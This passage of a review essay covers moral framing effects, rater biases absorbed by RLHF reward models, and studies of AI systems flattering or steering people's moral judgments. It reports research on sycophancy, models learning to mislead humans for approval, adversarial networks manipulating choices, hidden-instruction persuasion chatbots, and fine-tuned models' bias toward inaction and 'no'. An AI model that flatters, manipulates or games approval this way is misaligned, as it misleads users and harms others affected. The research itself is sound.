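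Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore a maximum. In the case of Nick's lie, between 22% and 46% of verdicts may depend on the order. Experiments that find no effect sometimes leave an even wider range. Lanteri and colleagues found that 46% of people accepted pushing the man in one order and 48% in the other. Anywhere from 2% to 94% of people could have judged differently in the other order, although Demaree-Cotton suggests treating such results as close to 100% stability. A figure near the top of that range is hard to believe, but the experiment does not exclude it.

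### How much error is too much

In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) warns against confusing consistency with reliability. Inconsistency does limit reliability, though. If 20% of people would switch verdicts between two equally common frames, at least 10% of verdicts are wrong, because each of those people is wrong under one of the frames. The other 80% might all be right or all be wrong, so anywhere from 10% to 90% of verdicts could be correct.

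This calculation makes the fourth step harder to establish. Sinnott-Armstrong avoided naming an exact limit, but he gave a 45% chance of error as an example of too much. Framing alone would guarantee that much error only if 90% of people changed their judgment between frames, and none of the moral judgments in Demaree-Cotton's survey shows a difference close to that large. To reach 45%, he would need evidence of other errors as well.

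A much lower error rate may still be too high when the stakes are serious. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard, and McDonald and colleagues add that moral mistakes can turn friends into enemies. Demaree-Cotton accepts that important beliefs may have to meet a higher standard, but she notes that order effects that only make people stricter will not lead anyone to permit something wrong. In Switch, though, being too strict means letting five people die instead of one.

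Several irrelevant factors can influence the same verdict. If three factors each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, about 49% of verdicts (1 − 0.8³) would depend on at least one of them. Demaree-Cotton raised this possibility but knew of no experiments on how such effects combine, and McDonald and colleagues still describe the question as open. The effects might also partly cancel out.

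The 20% could mean that everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are vulnerable all the time. Demaree-Cotton suspects something in between. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's week-to-week results fit this, since more than half of their participants reversed at least one judgment. But those participants saw the same wording both times, so a change in wording could not have caused the reversals.

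Someone might object that a person who needs evidence that framing effects are weak before she can trust her moral intuitions is no longer relying on intuition alone. Demaree-Cotton replies that removing a reason for doubt is different from supplying a reason for belief. For example, someone who learns that the lights in a gallery are not tinted can still believe a painting is red simply because it looks red.

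### When only the strength changes

Andow grants, for the sake of argument, that intuitions give reliable enough verdicts. He thinks framing effects are a problem anyway, because philosophers also rely on how strong an intuition is. Suppose John and Jane agree that it is wrong to claim benefits without being legally entitled to them, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If John feels strongly only about the first and Jane only about the second, they will probably favour different benefits systems. A frame that makes one intuition stronger and another weaker can therefore change someone's theory without reversing either verdict.

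Andow adds that a temporary change can have lasting results. He imagines a philosophy student whose class on duties to future generations always comes right after one on reproductive ethics. If this order weakens the student's intuitions about future people, some arguments will seem less convincing in class, and the student may spend years working on a different topic.

Most of his evidence shows more than a change in the strength of people's judgments. He cites the large order effects in Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, but in three of the four affected cases the average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many people changed their verdict. The trapdoor case is a better example of a change in strength alone, because its average stayed on the disapproving side in both orders. O'Hara and colleagues' finding that people condemned some acts less strongly when asked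 whether they were "blameworthy" instead of "wrong" is also a better example.

As a remedy, Andow proposes that philosophers rely on an intuition's verdict and ignore how strongly they feel it. He doubts that they can fully do this, because they often weigh intuitions without noticing. They would also need another way to decide between conflicting intuitions. Andow suggests finding out how many people share each one, or looking for an explanation that discredits one of them. But most people have conflicting intuitions about a sacrificial dilemma, so the first method may not help much there.

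### Agreement on what counts for and against an act

To avoid this problem, some intuitionists follow W. D. Ross and claim only that judgments about what counts for or against an act are justified without support from other beliefs. Andow's later experiments on such judgments also found order effects, and in some experiments more than a quarter of participants rejected statements that Ross would have considered self-evident.

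Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that these participants had misunderstood the question. Someone may disagree that saving five people "counts in favour" of pushing a man off a bridge simply because they think he should not be pushed. Dabbagh repeated two of Andow's experiments, giving some people the original questions and others a revised version that first asked whether the agent should act. The revised version then explained that each statement concerned one aspect of the act "evaluated on its own", and let people answer only "agree" or "disagree".

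| Result | Original questions | Revised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the statements, first experiment (427 people) | 70% | 90% |
| Agreed with the statements, second experiment (399 people) | 66% | 87% |
| Agreed that saving five counts in favour in Switch, when Switch came first | 91% | 95% |
| The same, when Switch came after Push | 62% | 93% |
| Counted a fact as relevant in only one of Switch and Push, second experiment | 26% | 12% |

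About 90% of participants also solved a simple puzzle about which of three people is the shortest, so much of the remaining disagreement may come from carelessness. The order effect was no longer detectable.

However, the revised questions made agreement easy by telling participants that the death was "a negative aspect" of the act and then asking them to agree that it counted against the act. Allowing only two answers also hides changes in the strength of people's judgments, such as the drop in Andow's average ratings.

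Even if Dabbagh is right, agreement about the reasons does not settle what to do. Someone who knows that five lives count in favour of turning the trolley and one death counts against it still has to weigh them, and the order in which the cases are presented could influence how they do so. Ross's view protects some intuitions from Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, but not the verdicts on Switch and Push that philosophers use to test their theories.

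### From hard cases to ordinary ones

Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child. He is very probably right. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of the evidence on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says that no story told beforehand would lead its author to endorse murder for fun. Researchers rarely use such cases because nearly everyone would give the same answer in every condition. Sacrificial dilemmas are much more useful because they set two serious considerations against each other and divide people.

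Results from these dilemmas probably exaggerate how unstable moral judgment is in general. People choosing who should get a kidney almost never departed from their usual answer in clear cases but often did in controversial ones. Verdicts on the surgeon who kills a patient for his organs reversed less than half as often as verdicts on diverting the poisonous gas. Demaree-Cotton cites a review of research outside moral judgment in which framing effects shrank or disappeared when people had strong attitudes, for instance about abortion, or were personally involved.

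Jennifer Cole Wright found that people's confidence predicted which cases would get stable verdicts. Andow points out that this does not show that strong intuitions resist framing. Suppose a frame lowers every rating by one point on a seven-point scale. A rating of 4.5 falls to 3.5 and crosses the midpoint, while a rating of 6.5 falls to 5.5 and stays above it. The frame moves both ratings equally but reverses only the weaker verdict, so a clear case may keep its verdict because its rating starts further from the midpoint.

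Much less is known about everyday moral beliefs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected earlier results for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general statements on harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its test-retest correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. The average for their own dilemmas was 0.66, which is just below the first range and within the second. This seems to be evidence that instability is not limited to hard cases.

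But correlations are a poor way to settle this. As in the surgeon case, when nearly everyone agrees with a general statement, answers to it could correlate weakly even if few people change their minds. These questionnaires also don't cover people's judgments of events in their own lives, such as a friend's broken promise.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also recognise that some of the instability may be measurement error, because people who read about sharks and swimmers on a screen may not take the question as seriously as a real decision. However, professional experience with a type of case does not remove every effect. Insolvency specialists thought worse of a rescue plan when they knew the company had gone bankrupt, even though many of them judged such matters at work. Outside the laboratory, people also rarely see the same case described in two ways, so they have less chance of noticing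 that the description influenced them.

People's judgments about clear cases are stable, but this is more reassuring for everyday life than for moral philosophy. Every serious theory condemns torturing a child for fun, so that verdict doesn't help in choosing between theories. Theories disagree about cases like Switch and Push, so philosophers need reliable verdicts on the cases where verdicts are least stable. A hospital with one ventilator and several patients who need it faces a similar problem.

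Some philosophers think the instability itself has been overstated. Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that early experiments made intuitions look unstable, but about two decades of further data suggest otherwise. Framing effects are an obvious problem for this view because they replicate well. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests they may be an extreme kind of stability. Someone can feel that the sure option is right in one version of a problem, that the gamble is right in the other, and that the two versions must have the same answer. All three intuitions can persist together, just as a visual illusion persists after people learn it is an illusion.

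This does not answer Sinnott-Armstrong, because at least one of the three intuitions must be wrong, but it does change what would help. Putting the two versions side by side might expose a fixed conflict, as it did for many participants in *Fallible but improvable*, whereas asking the same question again a week later would not.

### Why there is no overall error rate

No single percentage describes how much of people's moral judgment is noise or bias, because the share depends on which cases they judge. A researcher could make order effects as small as they liked by choosing suitable stories, as the Effective Altruism Forum survey notes. Suppose that 1% of verdicts on clear cases and 20% of verdicts on hard cases reverse within a week. If one case in twenty is hard, about 2% of all verdicts reverse, but if half are hard, about 10% do. Nobody has a representative sample of the moral judgments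 people make, so we don't know what share of real cases are hard.

The results for separate effects cannot be added up to give a total error rate for moral judgment. Some people who would change their verdict if the wording changed would also change it if asked again a week later, so adding the two percentages would count them twice. The same wording effect biases judgments if everyone reads one version, but mostly adds noise if the versions vary. Philosophers also disagree about whether outcome effects are errors.

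None of these figures include errors that people make under every frame. In societies where most people approved of slavery, many would presumably have approved regardless of how the question was worded or which case came before it, so a framing experiment would have shown their judgments to be very stable.

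## How training on human approval picks up errors of judgment

People's judgments also serve as training data. Developers of AI chatbots pay raters to compare answers, then train the system towards the kind of answer the raters preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing (pretraining), and that developers have usually fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The rest of the process has three steps:

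1. A rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, and picks the better one. One public collection of such comparisons, HH-RLHF, has about 160,000 training pairs.
2. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number. They adjust it until its numbers predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

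The raters take no part in the third step. The reward model stands in for them, on answers they have never seen.

### What the reward model assumes about raters

Developers usually fit the reward model with this rule:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)))

Here r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the rewards of the two answers, and β measures how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher reward. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, raters choose A 52% of the time when β is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. With β set to 1, this is the model that researchers fitted to people's choices about who should get a kidney.

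Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers normally give β one fixed value, which treats every rater as equally reliable in every comparison. Under the rule, raters' mistakes are most common when two answers are close, and are equally likely in either direction. The rule has no term for a rater who prefers an answer because of its wording.

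Random mistakes shrink the reward gap between two answers without changing which one gets the higher reward. Suppose careless raters reverse a fifth of all labels at random. An answer that should win 73% of its comparisons then wins about 64%, and the reward gap that fits the data (with β at 1) shrinks from 1 to about 0.57. Collecting more comparisons makes it more certain that the better answer gets the higher reward.

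When raters share a bias, the reward model learns it. Suppose every rater adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that describes a result as lives saved instead of lives lost. An answer that is worse by 0.3 but uses the favoured wording then scores 0.2 higher than a better answer that doesn't. The reward model that best predicts the raters will add the same 0.5, because nothing in the comparisons distinguishes it from real quality. Adding more raters with the same bias would only make the estimate of the 0.5 more precise.

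In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) simulated random mistakes by reversing some of the labels in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. For close comparisons, the choice rule predicts that reversing a share *s* of the labels multiplies the gap by about 1 − 2*s*, which would halve it at 25%, between the two measured figures.

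Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it ranks the preferred answer higher, but this accuracy showed little of the damage. In the small model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, and it stayed above 61% with 30% reversed. With 50% reversed, the labels carry no information, and picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The model's score for the chosen answer still rose as the number of answers increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

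Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu takes this as evidence that structured errors do more harm than random ones. The experiment is harsher than real life because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. The kidney studies found that people waver on close calls, but someone who wavers still gets some of them right.

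A reward model's biases can come from the pretrained language model it is built on as well as from its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports persistent differences between reward models built on the Llama and Gemma families in how they weigh agency (roughly, achievement) against communion (roughly, connection with other people). More preference data narrowed these differences. So a trained system can show a moral bias that its raters did not have.

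### How selection enlarges a small bias

A system in training produces its own wording, unlike a participant in a framing experiment, and training favours whatever wording scores well. A bias too small to matter in one judgment can therefore have a large effect on what the system writes.

A simplified example, with invented assumptions, gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that

approval = quality + framing bonus

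and that both parts vary independently across the answers a system might give, each roughly following a normal curve. McDonald and colleagues' corrected estimate of the average moral framing effect was a *d* of 0.22. If half the answers use the favoured wording, each answer's bonus lies 0.11 above or below the average, so its standard deviation is 0.11. When training selects answers for approval, each part contributes to the gain in proportion to its variance:

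share of gain from framing = framing variance / (quality variance + framing variance)

If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the share is 0.0121 / 1.0121, or about 1%. The table adds two other cases, and its last column compares the gain in quality with the gain that equally strong selection would produce if raters responded only to quality.

| Standard deviation of quality | Presentation factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.11 | Share of approval gain due to presentation | Gain in quality lost |
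|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 33% |

The difference in quality between the answers matters more than the size of the bias. Wording will rarely sway a rater who is comparing a good answer with a terrible one. But a well-trained system may produce answers that are all about equally good, and two answers to a hard moral question may be almost equally defensible. The rater's choice can then depend mostly on presentation.

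The 55% figure assumes that the bonus varies smoothly. If a system can only switch between two wordings, it can gain at most 0.11 from switching, however many answers it tries. In that case, choosing the best of a hundred answers would put framing's share at about a third. Nobody has measured how many independent presentation factors affect raters, so both the number and the size of the factors in the ten-factor row are guesses.

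In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out more generally when training makes a behaviour more common. They studied agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, but their result applies to any feature of an answer. Their idealised version of training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(λ*r*) among the original model's answers. They prove a similar result for picking the highest-reward answer from several.

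If a wording adds 0.2 to the reward but has nothing to do with quality, raters choosing between two equally good answers will pick the one with that wording 55% of the time (with β at 1). Training amplifies this slight preference. If the original model uses the wording in half its answers, training raises this to 73% when λ is 5 and to 88% when λ is 10. The change also depends on how often the original model uses the wording. If it never or always does, training can't change the rate because there is no variation to act on.

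Shapira and colleagues also tested their account on real models. Reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and this difference predicted which way behaviour would drift.

Training on human approval can raise approval without raising quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that such training raised people's approval of answers and computer programs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness, and that people accepted more wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported a similar pattern in a model's style. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%, but on the Marketplace benchmark the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

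These results are about factual mistakes and unsupported claims. Researchers could compare approval with correct answers, or test whether a program ran. They have no list of correct answers for moral judgments, so a gap between approval and correctness would be harder to detect.

### Moral biases in trained language models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the best-known study of moral judgment in trained models. In the first experiment, language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. Thirteen of these were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule. In those thirteen, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a preference for inaction over action regardless of which has the better result.

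A second experiment, with 474 people, found the same preference for inaction. It also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. People did not share this bias toward "no". Both biases appeared again in a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

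*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the stage of training at which the biases arise. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version that was only pretrained did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The researchers concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models for use as chatbots.

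This is suggestive, but it does not show that human comparisons are the cause. It concerns one family of models, and turning a pretrained model into a chatbot involves more than RLHF, including training on example answers. The models also could not have copied the bias towards "no" from people's own verdicts, because people did not have it. Raters may instead have favoured cautious answers when requests were risky, and the models may have carried that caution over to moral questions. If so, training on approval created an error that the raters would not have made themselves, but nobody has tested this explanation.

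Other evidence suggests that biases may originate earlier, in pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared their fine-tuning data.

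The two findings can both be true, because pretraining may leave a tendency that appears in a model's answers only after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues interpret their results this way. They studied general reasoning biases, and they fine-tuned their models on example answers, not with a reward model fitted to comparisons. So neither study shows what human comparisons in particular contribute to a model's moral judgments.

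Later work has measured the moral biases more carefully. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 dilemmas in pairs, in which doing nothing leads to opposite results in the two versions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. A friend will put the deer down if the driver says so in one version, and unless the driver objects in the other. A model counts as biased if it recommends doing nothing in both versions.

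The eight models did so in 6% to 55% of pairs. In each of the three families with a smaller and a larger model, the larger one was less biased. In Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger. But the model with the lowest rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recommended acting in both versions 23% of the time, more than any other model. Lee and colleagues picked dilemmas likely to reveal the bias. Averaged over the models, the rate was about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool, so the figures for the chosen dilemmas overstate how common the bias is.

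Recommending inaction in both versions isn't necessarily inconsistent. Someone who thinks intervening needs a stronger justification than standing by could refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it. Many philosophers accept some version of that distinction. The bias towards "no" is harder to defend, because the two questions are about the same choice.

Part of that bias, however, may come from the answer format rather than the model's moral judgment. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigated this in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models and 20 dilemmas.

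A model that answers "no" may be giving a negative verdict, favouring the word "no" or favouring its position in the list of options. Huang varied these separately by asking whether the model approved or opposed, reversing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest apparent bias was −0.91, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. Of this, −0.70 was a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 was a preference for the option printed last, with no detectable preference for a negative verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

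When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, the problem largely disappeared. Two AI judges agreed on 99.3% of the decisions. The decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.87. These models seem to have a reasonably stable judgment on each dilemma, which their yes-or-no answers can misrepresent. This qualifies the second bias that Cheung and colleagues reported but not the first, the preference for inaction, because Huang's experiment did not isolate it.

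None of these studies traces a moral framing or order effect from raters into a reward model and then into a trained system. There is good evidence that this kind of training passes on raters' biases in general, and trained models do show some moral biases, but it is still an inference that those moral biases came from raters. Researchers could test this by writing pairs of answers that give the same moral advice and differ only in whether they mention lives saved or lives lost. They could then measure which wording raters prefer, train a system on the raters' comparisons and check whether it uses the preferred wording more often than before.

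### Correcting for biased comparisons

The simplest precaution is to vary the presentation, for example by showing answer A on the left to only half the raters, which turns a preference for one side into noise. This does not work for the wording of the answers, because the wording is part of what the reward model scores. Developers can instead have raters compare an answer with a reworded copy and subtract any bonus the rewording earns from the reward, but this corrects only biases that somebody has already thought to look for. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction of this kind for agreement with mistaken users, as the smallest change that stops training from increasing such agreement.

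Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for comparisons that look biased. An AI judge estimates the probability *D* that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison then gets its own value:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*)))

The threshold θ sets how much suspicion it takes to discount a comparison, and *k* sets how sharply the discount begins. If θ is 0.5 and *k* is 10, for instance, a comparison with a *D* of 0.2 gets a β of about 0.95, while one with a *D* of 0.8 gets about 0.05 and hardly influences the reward.

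They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and they generated labels that usually ranked the biased answer higher. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer after training on these labels. Before training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β adjusted |
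|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle row also shows amplification, since a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer but the model trained with a fixed β gave it less than 2% of the time. Lowering β for every comparison did not help, because that changes the size of the reward gaps but not which answer has the higher reward. With three biased labels for each correct one, the choice rule ranks the correct answer higher only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of the biased labels.

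This method therefore needs some raters to get the answer right and a judge that can identify which ones did. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four types on which it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by a point at most. If every rater makes the same mistake, the adjustment can weaken the signal from their ratings but cannot provide the correct answer.

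The experiment also used simulated labels and tested reasoning errors with known correct answers, rather than moral judgments. In the Linda problem, one of the examples Horter and colleagues use, people think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which probability theory rules out. There is no comparable theory for deciding whether people judge Switch too favorably when it comes first or too harshly when it comes after Push. A judge asked to discount outcome effects or omission bias would have to take a side in unsettled philosophical disputes. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that developers correcting a language model must first choose which biases it should keep, and that this is an ethical choice.

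Replacing human raters with AI judges would still produce unstable judgments. An AI judge may share the raters' errors or have others of its own. Wu asked fifteen language models to compare pairs of answers, then pressed them to reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which this test ran correctly, the median model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

Asking raters to explain their choices would probably not catch many errors. Wu had 50 people compare answers, and in some trials secretly showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and many gave reasons that fitted the rejected answer. This suggests that they weren't firmly committed to their original choices, and that a plausible explanation is poor evidence of a considered choice. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, since the swap came afterwards.

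Some biases might be undetectable in any single comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may change which answers raters prefer. Raters often work under the same conditions, so they could share this bias, and their agreement would then look like reliability.

The hypothesis that strain affects raters' judgments was proposed without evidence that the effect exists. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, not from those who compare answers, although the same workers may do both. Experiments on incidental disgust found little or no average effect on moral judgment, which is a reason not to assume that a passing state matters much. Months of strain could still affect judgment differently from brief exposure to a bad smell.

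Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with five predictions and specify in advance how large an effect must be to count. They think strained raters might reward a style of intense emotional validation, so one part of the audit would look for that style in publicly available models. The style could easily have other causes, such as a developer wanting a warm chatbot. A more direct test would have the same raters judge the same comparisons before and after a period of distressing work, with a second group doing neutral work in between. Companies that employ raters could run this test because they control who does which tasks and when.

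## Experiments in which AI systems shift people's moral judgments

AI systems learn from people's judgments during training and can also change those judgments. In an early demonstration that did not involve morality, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that learned to steer people's choices in simple computer games. They first trained a neural network on records of ordinary play to predict what a person would do next. They then trained a second network, the adversary, against this model, because training it on real people would have taken too long. The adversary learned by trial and error how to push the model's choices towards a goal the researchers had set. New participants, recruited online, then played against the adversary.

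In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. An AI adversary had to make them prefer one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, although equal rewards would suggest an even split. In simulations, the adversary mostly assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw many of those rewards.

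In another game, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and had no information about the participant's responses. It still raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials.

In the third game, participants received money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to repay. When trained to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that acted at random. An adversary trained by the same method to equalise the two players' earnings narrowed the gap between them.

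Participants were not asked for a moral judgment in any of these games. The investment game comes closest because it involves trust, but the only measure was how much money people sent. Dezfouli and colleagues left to future research the question of how the weaknesses their adversary exploited relate to known cognitive biases. In a release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but said its implications were potentially "quite staggering".

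George, Iyer and colleagues later studied how the adversary succeeds. In *Attractor Inversion*, they modelled the first two games with much smaller networks, which are easier to inspect. They found that the adversary changes the preference a player settles into, instead of influencing each choice separately. Players' behaviour beforehand predicted their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60), and 36% of players resisted. They propose checking the records of real products for the same drift in users' preferences. This work does not concern moral judgment either. The experiments that do have mostly used chatbots.

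### Chatbots that take the user's side

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic when it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also took the user's side in 51% of Reddit forum posts in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature.

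The 49% appears to be the average of these three figures, which would make it a gap in percentage points. It can hardly be a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, a result of how the researchers chose the posts. The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements got an answer that counted, so the models explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements.

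Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had condemned and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed participants' answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical ones.

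| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed with a chatbot | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the reply's tone nor its label significantly affected these two judgments. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

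Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. This gives developers a reason to keep the flattery, because users' approval can become a training target and companies benefit when people return to their products. The other person in the conflict, such as a friend the user decides not to apologise to, has no say in the ratings or in whether the user returns.

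People also choose flattering chatbots when they can compare them with others. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

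Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, so their experiments can't show whether flattery made people more self-righteous or criticism made them more contrite. They had considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a three-week study, users of the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of the original effect. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

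An adviser's approval is normally evidence that a person acted well, because most advisers would object to bad behaviour. The flattering chatbots had instructions to approve of whatever the user had done, so their approval was no evidence that the user had acted well in the conflict. Participants did not know about these instructions, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research suggesting that users are unlikely to notice flattery.

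Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them seems to do little to reduce its influence on their moral judgments. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced their trust in the chatbot's integrity (*d* = 0.18), but they felt almost as much in the right as people who saw no banner (*d* = 0.08, not significant). The warning may still have helped slightly, since the results are compatible with a benefit of up to about *d* = 0.2. But if people had treated the chatbot's approval simply as evidence, they should have discounted it after reading the warning.

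### Chatbots that argue for a verdict

A chatbot can also change judgments by discussing the case. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"). After rating each scenario, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. The chatbot discussed the scenario in four of the eight conversations and an unrelated topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all the scenarios again.

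The chatbot discussed the scenario under hidden instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It mostly asked questions that brought up considerations on one side. To make someone stricter, it could ask about irreversible harm or the duties that come with a job. To make someone more lenient, it could ask what pressure the wrongdoer was under or whether the damage could be repaired.

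| Type of conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Unrelated conversation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The table covers the 26 people who had conversations of all three types and returned for the follow-up. Among all 47 who returned, arguments for leniency lowered ratings from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 at the follow-up. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed less consistently.

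The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway. Someone who gives an unusually harsh rating one day will probably give a milder one next time. This is regression to the mean. If ratings on the two occasions have the same average and spread, its expected size is given by

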